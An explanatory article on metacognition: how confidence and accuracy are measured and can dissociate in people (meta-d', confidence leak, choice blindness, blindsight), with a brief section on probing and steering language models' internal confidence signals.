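# Can an AI system's self-monitoring be separated from what it actually does?

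## What it means for self-monitoring and performance to come apart

Self-monitoring is any process a system uses to assess its own states, answers or actions. Psychologists call it metacognitive monitoring and have studied it in people for more than a century, mostly by giving them a task and asking how sure they are of each answer. The task also measures first-order performance, which is how well the person does the task itself, such as answering a question, remembering a word or spotting a faint light. People tend to be surer when they are right than when they are wrong, and harder tasks tend to lower both accuracy and confidence.

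How well people think they did sometimes differs from how well they actually did. A student may leave an exam certain of having failed and get a top mark, or feel fine and fail. Such mismatches could occur whether people have one ability with some noise in it or two abilities, one of which could change or break without affecting the other. A finding in which one ability changes and the other does not is called a dissociation. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) gives the example of someone who looks at noisy pictures of fruit and is equally good at telling apples from oranges and apples from peaches, yet is consistently more confident about the oranges. Rahnev adds that such cases are rare and often moderate in size, because most things that change accuracy also change confidence.

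The same question arises about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can answer a question and also state how confident it is, or carry out a task and then describe what it did. The people who oversee these systems would like to rely on such statements. The reliability of these statements depends on how the model's self-assessment is connected to the process it is meant to describe. Researchers have studied that connection for much longer in people.

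### Monitoring, control and three links

The standard vocabulary comes from memory research. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognition into an object-level, where learning and remembering happen, and a meta-level, which contains a model of those processes. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Through control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops processes at the object-level. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. They also allowed for a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but cannot control it.

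A student revising for a test monitors her learning when she judges how well she knows each item, and controls it when she uses that judgment to decide whether to move on or keep studying. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure of getting everything right. On the test they recalled only 49 per cent. We can't tell from that figure alone what went wrong. The students may have felt sure too early, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have stopped without ever feeling sure, which would be a failure of control.

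Nelson and Narens also saw that the confidence people report can differ from the confidence they hold internally. For example, someone who feels strongly about two good answers may give a low rating to the one she has to pick, because the other might be right. They therefore treated introspective reports the way a student of optics treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions need studying.

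Separating the report from the signal behind it leaves three links, and each can fail while the others hold.

- From internal state to self-monitoring signal. Whatever produced the answer has to leave some trace in a signal that assesses the answer. In blindsight, where people with damage to the visual cortex guess correctly about things they say they cannot see, this link seems to be the weak one.
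- From signal to report. A person may have a usable sense of being wrong and fail to put it into words or numbers, out of pride, or through a careless use of the rating scale.
- From signal to behaviour. Doubt ought to lead to something: a second look, a request for help, a change of mind.

Studies of healthy people suggest that self-monitoring signals influence behaviour, and can do so even when they are inaccurate. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (2019), people judged coloured displays and could choose to see a display again. They did so more often in conditions where their confidence was lower, even after controlling for accuracy and response times. A 2025 review, *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, describes a study in which French participants judged whether headlines on contentious topics were true. Their confidence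 was only weakly related to whether they were right, but the less sure they felt, the more they wanted to pay a small fee for information that would confirm or debunk the headline.

Measuring how people monitor their learning can change how they control it. *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?* (2026) explains that researchers usually measure monitoring by asking for judgments, and control by recording study time or choices to restudy. It also cites an experiment in which learners who had to judge their own learning then matched their study time less closely to the difficulty of the material. It is unclear how general this effect is.

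All of this evidence is correlational, and confidence can correlate with accuracy without any self-monitoring. Suppose a quiz player says "not sure" whenever a question is long, and long questions happen to be hard. Her confidence will track her accuracy rather well, but it won't depend on her memory, and a stranger reading the questions could produce the same ratings. Ruling this out requires changing what is going on inside her while keeping the question the same.

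That is the idea behind causal coupling, the condition in which changing an internal state changes the report of it, and changing the self-monitoring signal changes behaviour. Each link comes with its own test:

- Alter the state that produces the answer, with the question held fixed, and the self-monitoring signal should shift in the right direction. Weaken a memory, and confidence in it should drop.
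- Raise or lower the signal while leaving the answer alone, and the reported confidence should rise or fall with it.
- Make the same change to the signal, and later behaviour should follow: less checking when the signal goes up, more when it goes down.

If an intervention changes the system's self-report but not its behaviour, the system may be monitoring itself without using the result, like a driver who never looks at a working fuel gauge. The intervention also has to be selective. A blow to the head can't show how memory, confidence and conduct are connected, because it changes all three at once.

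### Measuring the two separately

None of this can get going without separate scores for doing the task and for knowing how well one did it. The percentage of right answers is a poor start, because it mixes ability with a taste for one response. Someone whose job is to say whether a faint light appeared can catch nearly every light by nearly always saying yes. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, therefore uses two rates: the hit rate, which is the share of real lights the person reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of blank trials on which she reports one anyway. The measure of performance is

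d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.25) is about −0.67. A person who says yes on 90 per cent of trials, whether or not there is a light, has equal hit and false-alarm rates and therefore a d' of zero. A person with a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25 has a d' of about 1.35. The same formula works for choices between two stimuli, such as left and right, if one of them is treated as the light.

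*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes two measures of confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a system's own correct answers from its errors. Metacognitive bias is a tendency to give high or low confidence overall, whatever the accuracy. The paper illustrates the difference with an invented quiz-taker who gets 60 per cent of questions right and is 90 per cent confident in every correct answer and 80 per cent confident in every error. She is badly overconfident but an excellent judge of her own answers, since anyone who knew her habits could use her confidence to sort the right ones from the wrong ones without a mistake.

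A common measure of sensitivity is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate correct answers from errors give 1, as the overconfident quiz-taker's do.

Two observers might each complete 100 trials of a two-choice task and get 75 right, with a d' of about 1.35. After every choice, they rate their confidence as high or low.

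| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with high confidence | 60 of 75 (80%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Errors with high confidence | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Trials with high confidence overall | 65 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| meta-d' | about 2.7 | 0 |
| meta-d'/d' | about 2 | 0 |

The two observers perform equally well on the task, and their overall levels of confidence are close. When the first observer is highly confident, she is right 92 per cent of the time (60 of 65), compared with 43 per cent (15 of 35) when she is not. The second observer is right 75 per cent of the time whether or not he is highly confident. His confidence is unrelated to whether his answers are right, so only the first observer is monitoring her own performance.

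The last two rows of the table need more explanation. It would be natural to put the two confidence rates straight into the formula for d'. Fleming and Lau advise against it, because the formula assumes two normal curves of equal width, and the internal evidence behind correct answers and behind errors does not form such curves even when the evidence behind the two stimuli does. Maniscalco and Lau devised meta-d' to get round this. The method works backwards. It starts from an ideal observer who has exactly the evidence that went into the choice and who wastes none of it when rating confidence, and it asks how good at the task that ideal observer would have to be in order to produce the confidence ratings in hand. If the observer favours neither response, the ideal rates are

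high confidence when correct = Φ(d'/2 − c) / Φ(d'/2)

high confidence when wrong = Φ(−d'/2 − c) / Φ(−d'/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve lying below x, and c is how strong the evidence must be before the observer calls her confidence high. Put in a d' of 1.35 and choose c so that the first rate comes to 80 per cent, as it does for the first observer. The second rate then comes to about 55 per cent. In other words, an ideal observer who was sure of 60 of her 75 correct answers would also be sure of about 14 of her 25 errors. The first observer was sure of only 5. To get rates of 80 and 20 per cent out of these equations takes a d' of about 2.7, and that number is her meta-d'.

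Because meta-d' and d' share the same units, their ratio gives metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the choice. A value of 0.7, in Fleming and Lau's reading, means that 30 per cent of that evidence is lost before the rating. The first observer's value of 2 looks impossible because it implies that her confidence draws on something her choices did not, but the raw counts support that implication. Her low-confidence answers were right less often than chance, so switching all of them would have raised her score from 75 to 80.

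These numbers deserve some suspicion. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, put 17 measures through the same tests on six large sets of data. All 17 passed the most basic one: when he deliberately corrupted a few per cent of the confidence ratings, every score fell. (Average meta-d' in one dataset went from 1.14 to 0.72 with 6 per cent of trials corrupted.) No measure passed everything, and meta-d' has several known faults:

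- It depends heavily on how easy the task is. Between the hardest and easiest conditions it rose by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, a huge effect. Dividing by d' removes most of this and slightly overcorrects.
- Both meta-d' and the ratio creep upwards when people simply use the top of the confidence scale more, although in principle bias should not affect them.
- The ratio becomes unstable when d' is near zero, because it then divides by a very small number. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d' above 1, or roughly 69 per cent correct.
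- It repeats poorly from one day to the next. With 400 trials a day, the ratio's test-retest reliability was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and with 100 trials it was 0.23.
- Mixing easy and hard trials can inflate it, and it applies only to two-choice tasks.

Rahnev also warns that a ratio below 1 does not always mean lost signal, and one above 1 does not always mean gained signal, because other features of the data can raise or lower it. He still keeps the ratio as the default because no alternative did clearly better. The evidence of poor reliability over time comes from a single dataset. Poor reliability is a serious problem for studies that correlate a person's score with, say, the size of a brain region, but much less of a problem for experiments that compare the same people under two conditions with performance matched.

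### Two ways to build a confidence signal

The simplest theory of confidence is that it just reflects the strength of the evidence behind a choice. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, point out that if this were true, conditions with equal performance should produce equal confidence, and the ability to tell one's correct answers from one's errors should always rise with performance. Experiments have contradicted both predictions.

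People who perform a task equally well can differ in how well they judge their own answers. In *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (2011), Song, Kanai and colleagues had 18 volunteers pick out an odd pattern by its contrast or its tilt, and kept adjusting the difficulty so that everyone was correct about 71 per cent of the time. The AUROC of their confidence, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, still ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. It had almost no correlation with how fine a difference in contrast or tilt a person could see (0.15 and 0.09), or with the person's average confidence (0.08 in both tasks). But people's AUROCs on the two tasks were correlated with each other (0.71). With only 18 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate link between eyesight and self-monitoring, but not a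 very tight one.

The simple theory might explain why some people score worse than the ideal by adding noise between the evidence and the rating, with more noise in some people than in others. But this noise would not explain why people in laboratory tasks often know they pressed the wrong button as soon as they press it. To account for both, Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, set out three models in a common notation. The difference between the models is easiest to see with numbers.

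Dots on a screen drift either right (s = +1) or left (s = −1). The observer receives a noisy internal sample of the motion, X_act, which is normally distributed around s with standard deviation σ. She answers "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Her confidence is the probability that her answer matches s, given the information she has.

In a first-order model, the signal that produced the answer also sets confidence. If left and right are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

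confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X_act| / σ²)).

The vertical bars mean the absolute value of X_act, so the exponential can never exceed 1 and confidence can never fall below 0.5. If her evidence had made "left" more probable than "right", she would have answered "left", so she can be unsure of her answer but can never think it is probably wrong.

The smallest fix is to let evidence keep arriving after the choice. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model. Suppose σ is 1 and X_act is 0.3. She answers "right" with a confidence of about 0.65. A second, independent sample then comes in at −1.0. Together the two samples favour "left", and the probability that her answer was correct drops to about 0.20, so she now knows she has probably made a mistake.

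In a second-order model, a partly independent signal evaluates the answer. There are two samples, X_act and X_conf, both centred on s, each with its own amount of noise, and with a correlation ρ between them. The part of the system that rates confidence sees only X_conf and the answer. It has to work out from these what probably went on in the part that chose. Fleming and Daw show that this is the same computation a person would carry out when judging someone else's answer. The probability of a direction s is proportional to

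P(s | X_conf) × P(answer | X_conf, s).

The first factor is the evaluator's own evidence about the dots. The second is how likely the chooser would have been to give this answer if the dots really moved that way. Suppose the samples have independent noise (ρ = 0), both standard deviations are 1, the chooser answered "right", and X_conf is −1.5. The evaluator's evidence alone gives odds of about 1 to 20 for "right". But this chooser is correct 84 per cent of the time, so her answer multiplies those odds by about 5. The resulting confidence is about 0.21, which is low enough for the evaluator to flag an error but higher than its own evidence would support.

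So the answer itself counts as evidence, and the second-order model, unlike the other two, predicts that people will judge their own accuracy better when they rate their confidence after answering than before. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in an existing study in which people decided whether a word solved an anagram. The model also predicts lower average confidence when people answer first. The data leaned that way, but the difference was not statistically significant.

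Some other patterns that look like self-knowledge do not help distinguish the models. As a stimulus gets clearer, people typically become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their errors. All three models, including the first-order one, produce this apparent error detection, so lower confidence on errors is weak evidence for a separate evaluator. Confidence that falls below the break-even point is much better evidence, though stimulus information that arrives late could also produce it.

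The second-order model can explain dissociations between self-monitoring and performance. Adding noise to X_conf but not to X_act lowers metacognitive sensitivity without changing performance. Changing the evaluator's estimate of how noisy the two samples are produces over- or underconfidence. If X_conf is more precise than X_act, meta-d' can exceed d', as it does for the first observer in the table. If the two samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order one and error detection disappears. Fleming and Daw claim only that some findings are hard to explain without this model, not that people always work this way.

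### The parts of a language model

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to language models. A few facts about how these models work make the application easier to follow.

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the numbers at every position, using information from earlier positions in the text but not later ones. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations, and they are the closest thing the model has to the internal states in psychologists' diagrams. The model uses the activations from the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the model then picks one,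 adds it to the text and runs the process again. It either always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often.

The probabilities the model gave to an answer's tokens, usually expressed as logarithms, therefore provide a score for that answer. Kumaran and colleagues treat this score as the counterpart of X_act, because the model used the same probabilities to select the answer. The parallel is close, but first-order confidence in a two-choice task cannot fall below 0.5, whereas an open question has thousands of possible answers, and the chosen token may have a probability of only 0.2. A low score can thus indicate that an answer is unreliable. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so no other token can have a higher probability than the one just chosen.

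A second-order signal would have to come from another source. Later positions can draw on everything before them, so a model could in principle evaluate an answer once it is complete. Kumaran and colleagues report that models store such an evaluation just after the answer ends. A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, which it generates token by token like any other text. This verbal confidence might draw on the answer's probabilities, on a separate evaluation, or on neither, if the model has merely learned how people talk about being sure.

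Researchers have two main tools for finding out which. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Researchers record the activations at one layer and position for several thousand answers, label each answer as right or wrong, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer and position, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

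Steering tests whether a model uses an internal signal. Researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs, such as the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and observe how the output changes. Testing for causal coupling requires this kind of intervention, and it is far better controlled than anything possible in a human brain, because the same model can answer the same question from an identical starting point with and without the change. The intervention still has to be selective. A large enough change will garble everything the model writes, so a fall in stated confidence means little unless the answers stay as good as they were.

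## Healthy people whose confidence changes while their accuracy does not

In the past 15 years, researchers have published well over 50 studies in which healthy people judging simple displays, such as moving dots or tilted stripes, were more confident in one condition than in another without being more accurate. Rahnev, who collected these studies in a 2026 review, treats the mismatches as exceptions, often of moderate size, to the usual agreement between confidence and accuracy.

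Overconfidence alone does not show that confidence can change separately from accuracy, because a habit of using the top of the rating scale would also explain it. Comparing two conditions in the same people rules out that explanation, since the habit is present in both.

The earliest example in the review comes from a 1981 memory experiment by the psychologist Endel Tulving. People studied a series of pictures, then had to pick the one they had seen from a pair. They chose more accurately but felt less sure when the wrong picture closely resembled the right one than when it resembled another picture they had studied. Tulving regarded this as a side issue, but later researchers set out to produce such results.

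### Three ways to move confidence

One way to change confidence without changing accuracy is to strengthen the evidence for both answers at once. Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, laid left-tilted stripes over right-tilted ones, added visual noise and flashed the result for 33 milliseconds. Twenty-four students said which stripes had the higher contrast and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In one version the weaker stripes had 35 per cent of the contrast of the stronger ones, and in the other 70 per cent. The second version would have been harder, so the researchers made its stripes stand out more from the noise, aiming for about 84 per cent correct in both versions.

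Average confidence was 2.42 with the stronger stripes and 2.17 with the weaker ones, a gap of about half a standard deviation, while d' showed no overall difference. The match in d' was imperfect, though, since making the task harder lowered d' more for the weaker stripes than for the stronger ones.

Koizumi and colleagues then tested whether the extra confidence was useful. Students had to press a key quickly when the stripes tilted one way and hold back when they tilted the other. The stripes that had produced more confidence made the students more ready to press, but no better at telling when they should.

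Confidence can also carry over from one judgment to the next. Rahnev, Koizumi and colleagues (2015), in *Confidence Leak in Perceptual Decision Making*, showed people 40 letters for one second, a mixture of Xs and Os in red and blue. People said whether there were more Xs or Os and how sure they were, then did the same for red and blue. Letter and colour were unrelated, so doing well on one question was no reason to feel sure about the other. Yet the two confidence ratings were positively correlated in 25 of 26 people, with an average correlation of 0.23.

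Lapses of attention could produce such a correlation, but they should also make people get both questions wrong together. This barely happened, as d' for colour was 1.69 after a correct letter judgment and 1.62 after a wrong one. Changing the difficulty of one task gave better evidence. In some runs the more common colour made up 29 of the 40 letters instead of 23, which raised accuracy on colour from 68 to 88 per cent. During those runs people also became more confident about the letters, though they judged them no more accurately. In a second experiment, 18 people expressed their confidence in two very different ways. For one task they moved a slider with a mouse, and for the other they chose between answering and taking a small guaranteed reward. Confidence in the two tasks still had an average correlation of 0.26, so a habit of pressing the same key twice can't be the explanation.

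Rahnev and colleagues argue that the carry-over is a habit that makes sense in everyday life but not in the laboratory tasks. Viewing conditions usually change slowly, so a driver who could read the last road sign clearly has some reason to trust her reading of the next one. In the laboratory tasks, seeing one item clearly was no reason to trust the next judgment, but people's confidence still carried over.

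The third method changes what people believe about their ability without changing the display. Van Marcke et al. (2024), in *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, gave students three similar tasks, such as deciding whether a field contained more red or blue dots. During practice, the students regularly saw invented scores comparing them with earlier participants. Each student's scores were good on one task, average on another and poor on the third. They then did 216 trials of each task without feedback, rating every answer from 1 (certainly wrong) to 6 (certainly correct).

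Among the 48 students in the analysis, confidence averaged 4.79 after good feedback, 4.64 after average feedback and 4.41 after bad feedback. Accuracy did not differ between the three types of feedback. The confidence gap between good and bad feedback shrank slowly, from 0.45 points in the first 72 trials to 0.30 in the last 72.

A second experiment produced a similar result with truthful feedback on every practice trial. Students practised one task only on easy trials, another on medium ones and a third on hard ones, and were right 95, 79 and 60 per cent of the time. On later trials of equal difficulty, their confidence averaged 4.88 after easy practice, 4.86 after medium and 4.64 after hard, so nearly all of the difference came from the hard practice.

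The formula for first-order confidence shows how a belief can change confidence without changing accuracy. Confidence depends on the observer's internal evidence, X_act, and its noise, σ. She doesn't know the true σ, so she uses her own estimate. If X_act is 0.5 and she thinks σ is 1, her confidence is 0.73. If bad feedback has persuaded her that σ is 1.5, it drops to 0.61. Her answer stays the same because it depends only on whether X_act is above or below zero. Van Marcke et al. use a more elaborate model in which evidence builds up over time, but the belief about ability affects confidence in much the same way.

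### Positive evidence and variance neglect

Feedback about ability gives people an obvious reason to change their ratings. The striped displays don't, and researchers disagree about why they work.

Koizumi and colleagues based their design on an idea known as positive evidence: a choice depends on the balance of evidence between two options, but confidence depends mainly on the evidence for one of them. Samaha and Denison (2022) define this bias as giving too much weight to the evidence for the correct option or, in some versions, the chosen one. In the strongest version, confidence does not depend at all on the evidence for the losing option. Strengthening both sets of stripes can then raise confidence, whichever option wins, while leaving the balance, and so accuracy, unchanged.

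Dozens of studies have found that the displays raise confidence. Rahnev points out that another mechanism could have the same effect, and he tests the strong version with a simulation of a different task. An observer judges which of two circles contains more dots. The circles hold 100 and 80 dots in the easy condition, and 100 and 99 in the hard one. Her impression of each circle's dot count is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on the true count, with a standard deviation of 15, and she chooses the circle with the larger impression. The simulation then applies two rules for when she reports high confidence.

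| | 100 v 80 dots | 100 v 99 dots |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83% | 52% |
| High confidence if the winning impression exceeds 110 | 27% | 43% |
| High confidence if the winner leads by more than 15 | 64% | 48% |

Under the first rule, the positive evidence rule, the observer is more confident in the condition where she is close to guessing. This happens because two circles with about 100 dots give her two good chances of an impression above 110, while a circle with 80 dots hardly ever produces one. Real people are less confident in the harder condition, as the second rule predicts.

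The idea has also done badly in comparisons with other models. Shekhar and Rahnev compared 13 models of confidence on three experiments, and it ranked 12th, 11th and 2nd. It did badly partly because it always predicts more confidence in errors when a task gets easier, whereas people often become less confident in their errors. It ranked 2nd in the one experiment where confidence in errors rose. A milder version, in which people consider the evidence for the option they didn't choose but give it too little weight, is harder to rule out. Rahnev cites one paper that did not support it, and leaves the question open.

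He favors variance neglect, an explanation he and colleagues first proposed in 2011. Some displays make the internal evidence both stronger and more variable, and people don't allow enough for the extra variability.

Suppose an observer answers "left" when an internal number is below zero and "right" when it is above. In the first condition, the number averages −1 when the correct answer is left and +1 when it is right, with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the averages are −2 and +2 and the standard deviation is 2. In both conditions, she makes a mistake only when the number falls more than one standard deviation from its average toward the wrong side, so she is correct 84 per cent of the time.

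Suppose she reports high confidence whenever the number is below −2 or above +2. She will do so on about 16 per cent of trials in the first condition and about 52 per cent in the second. She mistakenly treats the same number as equally good evidence in both conditions. A reading of +2 means a 98 per cent chance of being right in the first condition but only 88 per cent in the second. If she doubled her cut-offs to −4 and +4 in the second condition, she would report high confidence on 16 per cent of trials there too.

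People do adjust their cut-offs when the variability of the evidence changes a lot, but not far enough, so a gap in confidence remains. Variance neglect could also explain why magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex has made people less accurate and more confident, if the stimulation adds noise.

The idea is hard to test directly because researchers can't observe the internal evidence behind a person's decision. Shekhar and Rahnev therefore used artificial neural networks trained on visual tasks, where they could inspect that evidence. Three types of network showed the same separation of confidence from accuracy as people did, for three kinds of display, and in each case the stronger displays produced more variable evidence. This makes variance neglect plausible in people but doesn't prove that their brains do the same. A few experiments also found the opposite of what variance neglect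 predicts. In some studies of coloured patches, for example, people were less confident when displays had a higher average strength and more variability.

If variance neglect is right, confidence can change while accuracy stays the same, even without a separate system for self-monitoring. The observer in the example uses one number for both her answer and her confidence, as in a first-order model, and her only mistake is where she puts her cut-offs. The two conditions differ mainly in metacognitive bias, the overall level of confidence. Random noise in the ratings would harm her ability to tell her right answers from her wrong ones, but as Rahnev notes, it would tend to average out over many trials, so it wouldn't reliably make her more confident in one condition than in the other.

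### Reasons people make up

Besides rating their confidence, people can explain their choices, and those explanations can be wrong even when they sound reasonable. The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered.

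In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Some had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight cues, learning the pair doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that their mother used Tide. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. For some target words no one agreed, and for others the number who agreed was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

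These figures describe groups, so it is hard to judge any one student's explanation from them. If a cue raises the share of students giving an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who gave it after the cue would have given it anyway, and their mothers' choice of detergent may well have been the reason.

People can also report influences that were not there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a distressing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had added to the effect, and students who had not read it predicted much the same. The readers' reports were no better than the guesses of students who had not read the passage. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such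 questions from general theories about causes, and are right when the theory happens to fit.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. A cue may have been only one of several causes, so that people were right to name a different one as more important. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The researchers also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, and people might do better if they were interrupted in the middle of a decision or trained to pay attention to their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson had deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

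A card trick avoids the problem of judging individuals from group figures. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the face the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including those who said in a later interview that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Swaps between less similar faces were no easier to spot. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

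Some participants then gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had turned down, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Such a reason can't have produced the choice, so a single person's answer is enough to show that the reason was invented.

People may have noticed the swap but been too polite or embarrassed to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews afterwards had ruled this out, although they too relied on people's willingness to speak up. Or people may have missed the swap because they don't much care which stranger's face they prefer. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas after shoppers had chosen between them, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. According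 to the British Psychological Society's account of that study, trying to increase people's motivation made no difference.

Johansson and colleagues also compared the explanations people gave after a swap with those they gave for faces they had really chosen. Independent raters found them equally detailed, emotional and certain. This may mean that people often make up reasons for their real choices too, and that the swap only exposes the habit. But some answers suggest that people don't always make up their reasons. A few people, holding the photograph of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. They had missed the swap, but their reason fitted the face they had originally picked.

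## Correct guesses without confidence in blindsight

The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is far more extreme in blindsight than in healthy people. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that first receives signals from the eyes, and they say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field. But when experimenters show them something there and insist on a guess, they often guess right.

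The best-studied blindsight patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. Each hemisphere handles the opposite side of the visual field, so he thinks of himself as blind on his right. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reviews several decades of experiments with him. In one, a black circle flashed three times in the first or second of two short intervals, and GY had to say which. There were 100 trials at each of several places in his blind field. When he knew where the circle would appear, he was right 98 per cent of the time at one place and 97 per cent at another, yet he reported being aware of the circle on only 65 and 62 per cent of trials. Even if he was right every time he reported awareness, random guessing on the other trials would have given him an expected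 score of at most about 83 per cent.

GY's abilities are narrower than such scores suggest. He could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but not when the experimenters uncovered the patch slowly. He compared a moving object on his blind side to "a mouse under a blanket". Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O, but did no better than chance with shapes whose lines had the same orientations. Both patients may have been responding to edges and sudden changes rather than to colours and shapes.

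### Betting on a guess

Someone who says he saw nothing may just be cautious about claiming to have seen something. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey gave the blindsight patient GY a financial reason to act on any confidence he had. *Betting on Consciousness*, in Scientific American, describes how he had to say whether a faint pattern of stripes was present and then place a small or large bet on his answer. He was right 70 per cent of the time, but bet high on only 48 per cent of his correct answers. When he was aware of the stimulus, he placed high bets much as other people would.

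Persaud (2009) explains in *Post-decision wagering* that bets, unlike verbal reports, give people a financial reason to reveal what they know, even if they would be embarrassed to claim it. Bets also avoid words like "see" and "aware", which different people understand differently.

But bets also depend on attitudes to money. GY could bet one or two units, so at 70 per cent correct he would have won an average of 0.8 units a trial by always betting high and 0.4 by always betting low. Someone who hates losing might still bet low. Persaud cites a study by Dienes and Seth in which risk aversion was related to people's bets but not to their verbal confidence. GY also didn't need to know which guesses were right to see that he should always bet high, only that most of them were. His low bets may therefore partly reflect a low opinion of his guesses in general, which is a metacognitive bias.

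GY bet high on 48 per cent of his correct answers, but that figure doesn't show how well he could tell his right answers from his wrong ones. An ideal observer who is right 70 per cent of the time, favours neither answer and uses all her evidence when she bets could get the same score. If she is cautious enough to bet high on only 48 per cent of her correct answers, the equations behind meta-d' imply that she will bet high on about 24 per cent of her errors, even though her self-monitoring is perfect. Colin Clifford and colleagues made a related point with a model that reproduced GY's behaviour using the same sensory information for his answers and his bets. Persaud replied that GY still made profitable choices with that information in one task but not in the other, which is hard to explain if he was aware of it.

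The same researchers also had people study letter strings that followed hidden rules, then judge whether new strings followed them too. In this test, for which the bets on errors are available, people were right 81 per cent of the time. They bet high on 45 per cent of their correct answers and 32 per cent of their errors. An ideal observer with the same accuracy and caution would have bet high on about 9 per cent of errors. People monitored their answers poorly, but their bets still carried some information about which answers were right. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) argues that the statistical test in the original study could not handle such a partial link between bets and accuracy.

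### A cut-off left over from better eyesight

GY's denials and his good guesses mostly come from two different tasks. In a yes/no task, he decides whether a single display contained a light, so he needs a cut-off for how strong his internal signal must be before he says yes. In a forced-choice task, he knows that one of two intervals contained the light, so he only needs to pick the one with the stronger signal.

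Azzopardi and Cowey (1998), in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, measured his cut-off in both tasks. The neutral point is halfway between the average signal from a blank display and the average signal from a light. His cut-off was close to this point in forced choice and 1.87 standard deviations above it in the yes/no task.

In 2012 Ko and Lau suggested that the cut-off is so high because patients keep the one that suited their eyesight before the injury. Suppose that internal signals from blank displays average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that signals from lights averaged 4.7 before the injury and average 1 after it.

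| | Before the injury | After, with the old cut-off | After, with a neutral cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for saying yes | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.5 |
| Says yes to a light | 99% | 9% | 69% |
| Says yes to a blank | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| Correct in forced choice | nearly 100% | 76% | 76% |

With the old cut-off, the observer denies seeing 91 per cent of the lights but picks the right interval three times out of four. Her cut-off is 1.85 above the neutral point, almost the same as GY's. A single signal and an out-of-date cut-off are enough to produce both the denials and the good guesses.

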